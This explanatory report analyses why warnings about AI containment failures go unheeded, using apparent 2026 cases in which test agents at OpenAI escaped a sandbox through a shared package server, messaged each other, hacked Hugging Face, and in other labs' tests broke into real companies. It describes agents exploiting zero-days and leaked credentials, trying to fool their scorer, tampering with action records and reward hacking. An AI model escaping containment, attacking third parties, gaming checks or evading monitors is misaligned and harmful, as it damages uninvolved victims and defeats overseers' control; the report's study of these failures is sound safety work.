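# Why warnings about AI security failures and loss of containment are often not acted on

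## Foreseeable failures and the steps from warning to action

Organisations that run hazardous technology often receive warnings before something goes wrong, and often fail to act on them in time. Artificial intelligence is now one of those technologies, because AI companies test systems that can break into computers, and other businesses connect similar systems to their email and customer records. In July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that its on-call staff had received an alert two weeks earlier but had not thought it reason enough to stop the test. Whether somebody should have acted on a warning like that depends on how good the warning was, what anyone could have done about it, who would have borne the burden, and where inside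 the organisation the response stopped. Judging this requires a few technical terms and some care to avoid hindsight bias.

### Agents, sandboxes and flaws

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The tools can be ordinary. OpenAI's test agents had a command line, the programming language Python, a web browser and a way to install software. An agent asked to repair a program might read the code, run it, look up the error message, change a line and run it again, without a person approving each step. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on what its tools can reach as well as on how capable the model is.

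Operators limit that reach with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from other systems and the internet. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent that has to install software needs a route to wherever that software is stored, and the route is itself software that can have flaws.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. Examples include a factory password that nobody changed and a programming error that makes a server run commands hidden in an uploaded file. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the machines on which someone installs it, so a vulnerability can stay dangerous for years after a patch is available. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, for which no patch exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*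 (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it. Nobody can warn of a particular zero-day until someone discovers it, but engineers can still warn that a sandbox with a single barrier will fail when an attacker or an agent finds a zero-day in that barrier.

Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person or group, for example a criminal who has a chatbot write software for extortion. Loss of containment means that an AI system reaches systems, data or networks that its operators meant to keep out of its reach, whether or not anyone intended it. The term covers much milder events than the "loss of control scenario" of Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Operators can lose containment of an agent and still be able to switch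 it off. The distinction between misuse and loss of containment also affects who most needs the warning. To prevent misuse, a developer has to watch its users, most of whom it does not know, whereas a company that tests an AI system controls the barriers around its own test environment.

### What makes a failure foreseeable

After almost any disaster, somebody can point to a person who predicted something like it, so the existence of a prediction is a weak test of whether the disaster was foreseeable. A prediction that criminals will one day use AI for hacking may be right, but it is too general to act on. A specific warning identifies the system at risk and the way it could fail. For example, an engineer might warn that a named server still accepts an old password, and that an agent could use the password to get out of the sandbox. Her employer could act on that warning immediately.

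One can judge whether a failure was foreseeable by checking documents for who gave the warning and who received it, how specific it was, how long before the harm it came, and whether a remedy existed at the time. A failure was foreseeable in the strong sense if a specific warning reached people able to act on it while there was still time to apply an existing remedy. If there was only a general forecast, the failure was foreseeable only as a kind of event, and one could reasonably expect the organisation to make general preparations, such as backups or a second barrier. Documents can also show what the remedy would have cost, which helps in judging whether the decision to run the risk was right. That decision can be right even when the failure was fully foreseeable, if preventing it would have cost more than it was worth.

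Lead time is the time between the first specific warning and the harm. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the remedy takes. Three weeks is enough to change a password but not to replace every computer in a hospital. A remedy can also become unavailable. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot recall it after release, and a warning that arrives the next day is too late for the most obvious precaution, which is not releasing the model.

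### Six steps from warning to action

Suppose a university keeps old research files on a server that hasn't been patched for two years, and a scanning program flags it. A technician has to notice the alert among the others in her inbox. She has to understand that the flaw would let an outsider read the files, and then tell someone with the authority to take the server offline for patching. That person has to decide to do it, even though a professor needs the files for a grant application. Someone then has to install the patches, and someone has to check that the fix worked, because patches sometimes fail to install and there is sometimes a duplicate server that no one remembered.

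A response to a warning can stop at any of six steps: noticing the warning, understanding it, passing it on, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and checking the result. These failures look the same from outside, where nothing seems to happen before the server is compromised. They need different remedies, however. Better scanning won't help a university whose managers have read the warning and declined to pay, and a bigger budget does little good if the technician's message never got past her supervisor.

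The list resembles the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, which Bengio and colleagues include in their glossary as a framework for decisions that people revise as they see results. The cycle adequately describes a single decision-maker, but in an organisation the person who observes is seldom the person who decides, so passing the warning on needs its own step.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

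Whoever takes the decision has to set a certain expense against an uncertain harm. A simple rule is to act when

probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the risk that the remedy removes > cost of the remedy.

A version of this appears in the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, about a barge that came adrift in New York harbour. Judge Hand (1947) made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the vessel would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury and the burden of adequate precautions. The share of the risk removed is an addition to Hand's formula, needed because few precautions in computer security remove a danger altogether.

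An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. A laboratory learns that its test environment has a 1% chance of a breach that would cost $500 million in total, so the expected loss is $5 million. A pause for repairs would cost $2 million and halve the chance of a breach. That would cut the expected loss by $2.5 million, which is $0.5 million more than the pause costs. Now suppose that the laboratory would bear only a tenth of the loss, while its customers, other companies and the public bore the rest. Economists call a cost that someone's decision imposes on others an externality. The pause is now worth only $0.25 million to the laboratory, an eighth of its price, so a manager who refuses it may have fully understood the warning.

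On these figures, the pause is worthwhile for society once the chance of a breach exceeds 0.8%, but for the laboratory only once it exceeds 8%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented breach to within a percentage point, so the engineers and the manager are likely to argue about whether the danger is real, even though much of their disagreement is about who would bear the loss. If the law made the laboratory bear more than 80% of the loss, the pause would be worthwhile for the laboratory too.

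The rule is crude because it measures every harm in money, including deaths. It also assumes that the firm could pay its share, but a company worth $100 million cannot lose $500 million, so bankruptcy limits how much its owners can lose. The rule also considers each warning alone, but a manager may receive fifty in a year, and pausing for each would cost $100 million. That money is well spent if each warning carries a separate 1% risk, but not if most are unfounded, and the manager may not be able to tell which is the case.

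### Why people dismiss alarms

False alerts are common even when the monitoring is good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company carries out a million test runs and 100 of them involve a real breach of the sandbox. Its monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. The staff then receive 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At ten minutes an alert, checking them all would take one person most of a working year.

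Most people would guess far higher, because they focus on the monitor's accuracy and forget how rare breaches are. This is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

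Catching more breaches would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every one, only 100 of its 10,099 alerts would be real. The rate of false alarms matters more. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 11,000. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer network with a million log entries and two intrusions a day. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector missed nothing, and by then, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". His evidence about how people react is weaker than his calculation, because he knew of no experiments on security staff. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

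Still, it would be wrong to ignore every alert because any one of them is unlikely to be real. If a breach would cost even $100,000, an alert with a 0.9% chance of being real is worth about $900 to resolve, and ten minutes of someone's time costs much less than that. Stopping the whole test for each alert, however, would be absurd. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes rules based on waiting times as a compromise. Another compromise is to run a second check on everything the monitor flags. With the same error rates as the monitor, it would leave 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones, which a small team can handle, but it would miss nine more breaches. These figures hold only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the monitor,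 and two checks that look for the same signs will tend to make the same mistakes.

So a dismissed alert is poor evidence of carelessness until one knows how many others like it the staff saw that week.

### Hindsight

People looking back have a different problem, because the one alert that mattered now stands out. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in three experiments published in 1975.

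*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage concerned a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814; others described a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

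In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than students who had read no ending. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read that the British had won rated this detail 5.78, while those who read no ending rated it 4.28. A memo in a company's files can likewise seem more important after a disaster than it did before.

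In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not known the ending. The difference shrank only to 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points. This task is close to what an investigator does when judging an engineer or a manager. *I knew it all along* reports that the effect persisted in a later experiment even when participants knew about the bias and had been told to avoid it.

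The size of hindsight bias is still disputed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which varied with people's familiarity with the task. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find one. This evidence is a reason to read old warnings carefully, but it is much too weak to excuse everyone who ignored one. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it did not say how people should have interpreted those signals at the time.

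Good intentions seem to be a weak protection against hindsight bias, so the accounts of the eight cases follow set rules. They date each warning and separate what people knew before the harm from what investigators learned afterwards. They do not count a general forecast as a specific warning, and they assess a remedy by whether it was available then and what it would have cost. The cases include warnings that people heeded, because choosing only disasters would bring the bias back. Anyone who searches the files after a disaster will find some sort of warning. The hardest number to recover is how many equally specific warnings in the same organisations and years turned out to be false alarms.

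## OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in, May to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models and testing how well they could hack. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software with a particular vulnerability and must write an attack that uses that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct access to the internet, but all of them could reach a shared server that fetched software packages from the internet and supplied them to the agents. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software.

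Most of what is publicly known about events inside OpenAI comes from the technical report the company published on 26 August 2026. The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure, and the outside researchers who studied the agents' behaviour did not check it. It dates many events to the minute, but it gives few reasons for staff decisions and does not estimate the cost of the alternatives.

### Messages between agents, April to June

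OpenAI meant agents to use the package server only to fetch software. The first known case of an agent writing a file to it was on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the server, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did not need a vulnerability to build it because OpenAI had given them a shared login for the server.

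By 26 May agents had found a way through the server to the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

That was the first specific warning that anyone at OpenAI is known to have received. It identified the faulty barrier, which agents had already got through. The team may not have realised how many agents were involved, since OpenAI mentions only one agent's messages. OpenAI has not identified the team or said what the team did next, so it is unclear whether the team thought the matter unimportant or reported it to someone who did nothing. Either way, the leaders who dealt with the server's failure in July did not know about the message board.

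Acting in May would probably have taken little effort and caused limited disruption. OpenAI's engineers eventually needed about two days to withdraw the shared login from new work and restrict what agents could request from the server. The same changes in May would have interrupted training runs that installed software from the server. They would also have closed the message board, at least for a time, and made the internet harder to reach. OpenAI would not have had to cancel a model or postpone a product.

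### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software and gave themselves administrator rights. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the internal network for machines that would accept a connection. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run. They also recognised that its agents were using the server as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

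Someone had investigated the alert and found that it was real, so a flood of false alerts cannot fully explain this decision. The response stopped later, when staff had to judge what the activity meant and what to do about it.

OpenAI has not explained the advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so staff may have taken signs of hacking as the test working normally. But OpenAI had assigned the agents a program to attack, and that task did not require them to scan the company's network or exchange messages with agents in other sandboxes. The staff on call also did not know about the administrator-level takeover, which OpenAI says it discovered on 5 July, more than a week after it happened.

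Stopping the run would have wasted some of the computing time already spent on it and delayed the results. The model that later did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so delaying its tests would not by itself have held up a product, but the July tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI has published no figures for any of this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts roughly estimate the computing costs of OpenAI's later investigation at between $4 million and $15 million.

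Suppose that stopping the run would have cost $1 million, an invented figure, and would certainly have prevented the break-in. Counting only the cost of the investigation, stopping would have been worthwhile for OpenAI if the chance of such a break-in was above 25% using the low estimate of that cost, or about 7% using the high one. Including OpenAI's other losses and Hugging Face's losses would lower the threshold considerably. An employee on call had none of these numbers and would have had to justify a definite delay by pointing to a danger that nobody had yet seen.

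### The outage and the restart, 4 to 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. This time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and added programs that could run commands, which together meant that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials.

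On 5 and 6 July the engineers rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which was some evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight (UTC) agents were on the internet again.

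The repair competently addressed the problem that the responsible leaders thought they had, and the rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these leaders did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' messages. But the internal team had seen the board in late May, and the responders of 27 June had described it.

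This mattered because OpenAI had trained the research model partly while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Wiping the server removed the agents' notes, but not anything the model had learned about leaving notes and looking for them. On the afternoon of 8 July, agents running on this model found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. A leader who knew about the first board would have had reason to expect a second one.

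By 7 July OpenAI had already paused testing for about two days. A longer pause would have delayed the results further, and nobody knew how long engineers would need to find every remaining flaw in the server. On 20 July, after discovering the break-in, OpenAI first cut all outgoing network access from the test environment, then blocked the agents' access to the package server and eventually removed the server. It could have taken these blunter measures on 5 July, but tests that needed to install software would have had to wait until engineers found another way to supply it.

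### The intrusion and its discovery, 8 to 20 July

The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package server with login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They then used further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They obtained the first internal information from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July and ran their first command there that afternoon. From that server, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

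Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the operation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

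By OpenAI's count, agents ran commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system, and copied some private data. They also broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, to store files and stolen credentials. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

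Nobody at OpenAI noticed this while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

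Even then, the discovery depended on a separate attack. On 19 July agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and at 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines. OpenAI has not explained the delay. Staff presumably spent part of it working out what the alert meant. OpenAI later began building a tool to halt such tests quickly across the company.

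On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to an intrusion into its own systems. The two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

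The burden on others is hard to measure. Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion it had not started, although flaws in its own systems had helped the agents. OpenAI's report does not estimate this burden. Later, in the week of that report, the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and attorneys general of other states asked it to preserve documents. On 27 June, the person deciding whether to stop a test run had little reason to weigh any of this against letting it continue.

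### Tasks without a known solution

Agents that could complete their tasks had little need for help. The ExploitGym paper had suggested that some of the test's tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found after the break-in that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

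This does not prove that the unsolved tasks caused the break-in, because difficult tasks would attract more discussion on any message board. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and it had let some work far longer than its public products allow. An agent with a lot of time and no legitimate way to succeed will try increasingly unusual approaches, and some of those led out of the sandbox.

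Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out a way to generate the hidden text for any task. But the agents had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Much of their joint effort went into finding a way to fool the scorer, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how it worked rather than for answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the record of actions, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

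OpenAI could probably have counted the unsolved tasks before July using only its own earlier results. But deleting all 198 would have weakened the test. A test of maximum ability needs tasks that no model has solved yet, because a newly solved one is the best sign that a model has become more dangerous. Letting agents report that a task seemed impossible and stop, or giving them less time, would have weakened the test less.

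### Workarounds that earned rewards

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rates each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated attempts more likely. If the scorer checks only the result, a workaround that produces the right result scores as high as doing the task as intended. Training then makes the workaround more likely, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

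After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found several examples. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test setup, got at the original and copied it, and the scorer rewarded the copy. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time from there, which also earned a reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents began probing the systems around them in such ways more often.

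None of this was a specific warning, because OpenAI found these cases only afterwards. But reward hacking was already known as a general problem. OpenAI had written about it a decade earlier, and acknowledges in its technical report that it occurs in all of today's leading language models. OpenAI also described the break-in as the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The combination may have been unexpected, but its parts were not independent accidents. OpenAI had chosen the tasks and trained the model to be persistent. It had also trained its models to work with other agents, and it believes that the improvised messages grew out of this training.

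### The employees' emails

The warnings in OpenAI's technical report all came from observing agents. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI's own staff had also warned executives. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the article, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in full as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. According to the article, two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that each time the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

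OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that OpenAI continues to improve its security practices but recognises "a need to move faster". The article includes no specific denial of the emails.

The reporters saw messages from the exchange, so it is unlikely that the employees invented the warning after the event. But the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from people the article does not name, who may have had their own grievances. The article also discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. It says the emails were sent "months" beforehand, but does not give their date or name the executives who replied. It does report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day decisions about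 security.

It is also uncertain how specific the emails were. They identified the systems at risk, which were the newest models during testing, and a missing safeguard. Nothing in the article suggests that they predicted an escape to the internet or an attack on another company. But a manager did not need that prediction to act, because the remedy was better monitoring regardless of what the agents might do.

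OpenAI's findings support the employees on this point. In its technical report, the company estimated that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring before the break-in, but mostly on agents that wrote code for its staff and less on research tests. According to Fortune, the new controls, which include more use of AI models to monitor other models, add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. In the emails, the executives gave delay as their reason for objecting.

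If the account is accurate, the executives had read the warning in the emails, had the authority to act on it, and put the schedule first. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the observation of late May and the alert of 27 June never got as far as a decision. The two accounts are compatible, and each points to a different weakness. Better internal reporting would have helped with the agents' messages, but not with the emails, which had already reached the executives.

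Other complaints about OpenAI's security are weaker evidence in this case. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, November 2026) cited five people familiar with the matter and reported that staff had been warning leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some of the staff had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. They feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology. This is a different failure from agents escaping a test, and protections against theft do not necessarily contain an agent. In the longer text that NDTV carried, OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and hostile states. The Reuters account makes the story of the emails more believable because it describes the same priorities, but it should not count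 as a forecast of the break-in.

### Clear signals or hindsight

Axios concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI's own concession, made with hindsight, was milder. One argument that the warning signs were clear is that each was more serious than the one before. In late May agents broke the rules by reaching the internet, in late June they scanned the company's network, and by 5 July staff knew that agents had taken over a server. All three incidents involved the same package server.

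The best argument for the other side is that the agents escaped in July through zero-days in the package server and entered Hugging Face through different zero-days in its systems. An engineer who checked the rebuilt server on 7 July against every published list of vulnerabilities could have declared it safe in good faith.

This argument was strong in May, but much weaker after 5 July. OpenAI knew by then that agents in the same test had found an unknown flaw in the same server, since its engineers reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. Relying on a patch made sense only if the agents were unlikely to find another flaw, and the company had just seen good evidence that they might. OpenAI also didn't need to know what the next flaw would be to defend against it. Cutting the server's internet connection, as the company did on 20 July, would have removed that route out of the sandbox whatever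 flaws the server still had.

OpenAI's estimate of what its new monitoring would have caught also needs some caution. The company improved its detection methods for exactly the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the break-in, so, like Fischhoff's students who had read the ending, it already knew what had happened. A monitor built in May, without that knowledge, might have missed more or raised many more false alarms. Still, the agents' intentions were fairly clear. In a passage that OpenAI published, one agent reasoned that "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token", called this "arguably unauthorized", and then gave its goal as a reason to go on.

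Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gives some evidence that the event surprised informed people. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got wrong before the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of them leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that they were trying to steal answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help others, or to tamper with the records of their actions. An expert was this wrong even after the break-in had become public, so it would be unfair to expect a technician to have foreseen all of it in June.

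However, Cotra was mostly surprised by the scale of the attack and how the agents organised it. A technician deciding whether to stop a test only needed to know that agents were getting out of their sandboxes, not that 700 of them would work together or that Hugging Face would be the victim. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May knew more about these escapes than Cotra did when she began her investigation.

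The answer therefore depends on the date and on whose knowledge counts. The observation in late May came 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face, the alert of 27 June 14 days before, and the discovery of the server takeover 6 days before. Each interval was longer than the roughly two days OpenAI needed for its July repairs, and halting the tests would have taken less time. In May, the agents had done little harm, so a repair would have been a reasonable response, but a full halt might not have been. By 5 July, staff had seen unauthorised internet access, messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and a takeover of the server. Another loss of containment was then foreseeable in the strong sense for the company as a whole, even though the leaders who approved the restart did not have all the facts.

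The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to judge. If the staff on call had traced dozens of similar scans to harmless test runs that month, their advice was an understandable mistake. If it was the first time they had seen agents use a server to send each other messages, it was a poor decision even given what they knew that day. OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle this.

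## The same kind of test failure at several laboratories, 2026

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and other organisations attacked third parties. During tests that the security company Irregular ran for AI developers, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all broke into real systems. In late July, agents in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Nobody noticed the first of these incidents for months, so other organisations could not take it as a warning during that time.

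### Earlier breakouts at security firms

In 2019 Anthony Pillitiere, a co-founder of the security company Horizon3.ai, ran a prototype of its agent on his home network. The agent found the control page of a sound card, searched the web for the factory password and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it move beyond his network and scan other systems. The company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, described such breakouts at a conference in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*.

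XBOW, whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems with permission, had a similar experience in about December 2025. XBOW's *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* says that staff were testing a feature that shows what an attacker could do after finding a flaw, and forgot to switch on its safety controls. The agent stole login credentials, used them to list the users and channels of a Slack workspace, and began exploring cloud accounts. XBOW says that all this stayed inside its laboratory. It disclosed the episode only in the week that OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported. XBOW's post also promotes its product.

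Earlier publication would have helped only a little. A story about a sound card is only a general forecast to an AI company in 2026, because it doesn't identify the faulty barrier. Similar evidence was also available elsewhere. In December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, researchers working with an Alibaba model called ROME noted that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside servers. AI companies could have known from such evidence that agents overstep their limits, but Anthropic didn't know that one of its limits was missing.

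### The tests run by Irregular

In Irregular's capture-the-flag tests, a model had to break into the computers of an invented company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, an unnamed source said that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each expected tests with internet access to run.

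Another mistake made this one worse. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for one target company that a real website already used. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks invented names but missed this little-known site. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

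Two other Claude models did damage in different ways. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. The other model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the application was real.

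Anthropic discovered the three incidents only because OpenAI had published its own failure. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 past test runs and halted its hacking tests. By the next day it had found the incidents, which occurred in six runs, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

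The search had missed a case. In August, Anthropic came across more runs with internet access while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator. In one, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then ran an automatic filter over about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. Anthropic found no further case of similar severity.

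On 4 August, OpenAI also disclosed a break-in during one of Irregular's tests, and Meta confirmed one the next day. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such incidents on his blog, quotes reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google had known since July but confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. That is a fair argument that the public didn't need to know, but other testers can learn as much from a near miss as from a serious break-in.

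Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario. Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, which would mean that the open connection was a wider weakness in Irregular's tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the affair as a failure in the supply chain for tests. A shared supplier can repeat one mistake at several companies, but it is also well placed to warn them all at once. It is not publicly known how quickly Irregular warned its other customers. Irregular waited to publish its account until after its customers had made their statements, out of respect for their disclosure processes.

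### Why nobody noticed

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 records chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the incidents. Irregular adds that the incidents usually happened late, after hundreds of steps, and that existing monitoring software flags most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. This is an extreme case of the false alarm problem, because the monitor has to find illegitimate hacking among thousands of legitimate examples.

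Engineers could have detected the problem without judging the agent's hacking. The test machine was supposed to be offline but was exchanging data with the internet, and a simple log of its connections would have recorded this whatever the agent intended. An engineer could also have tried to open an outside web page from the machine before the first run. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring the tests live, would have revealed the problem sooner.

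At a conference on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported. He said the "isolation guards" had not been set up as intended. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the head of another testing company told Axios that the time for testing a model before release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days. But spending an hour to check the connection would have lengthened a 48-hour job by only about 2%. The speed benefited the developers and left much of the risk with companies that had never heard of the test.

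Lahav also called the fix "very straightforward" and said it was made on the same day "where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, because the first known break-in was in January. The fault lasted about six months, even though fixing it took a day.

### What the models understood

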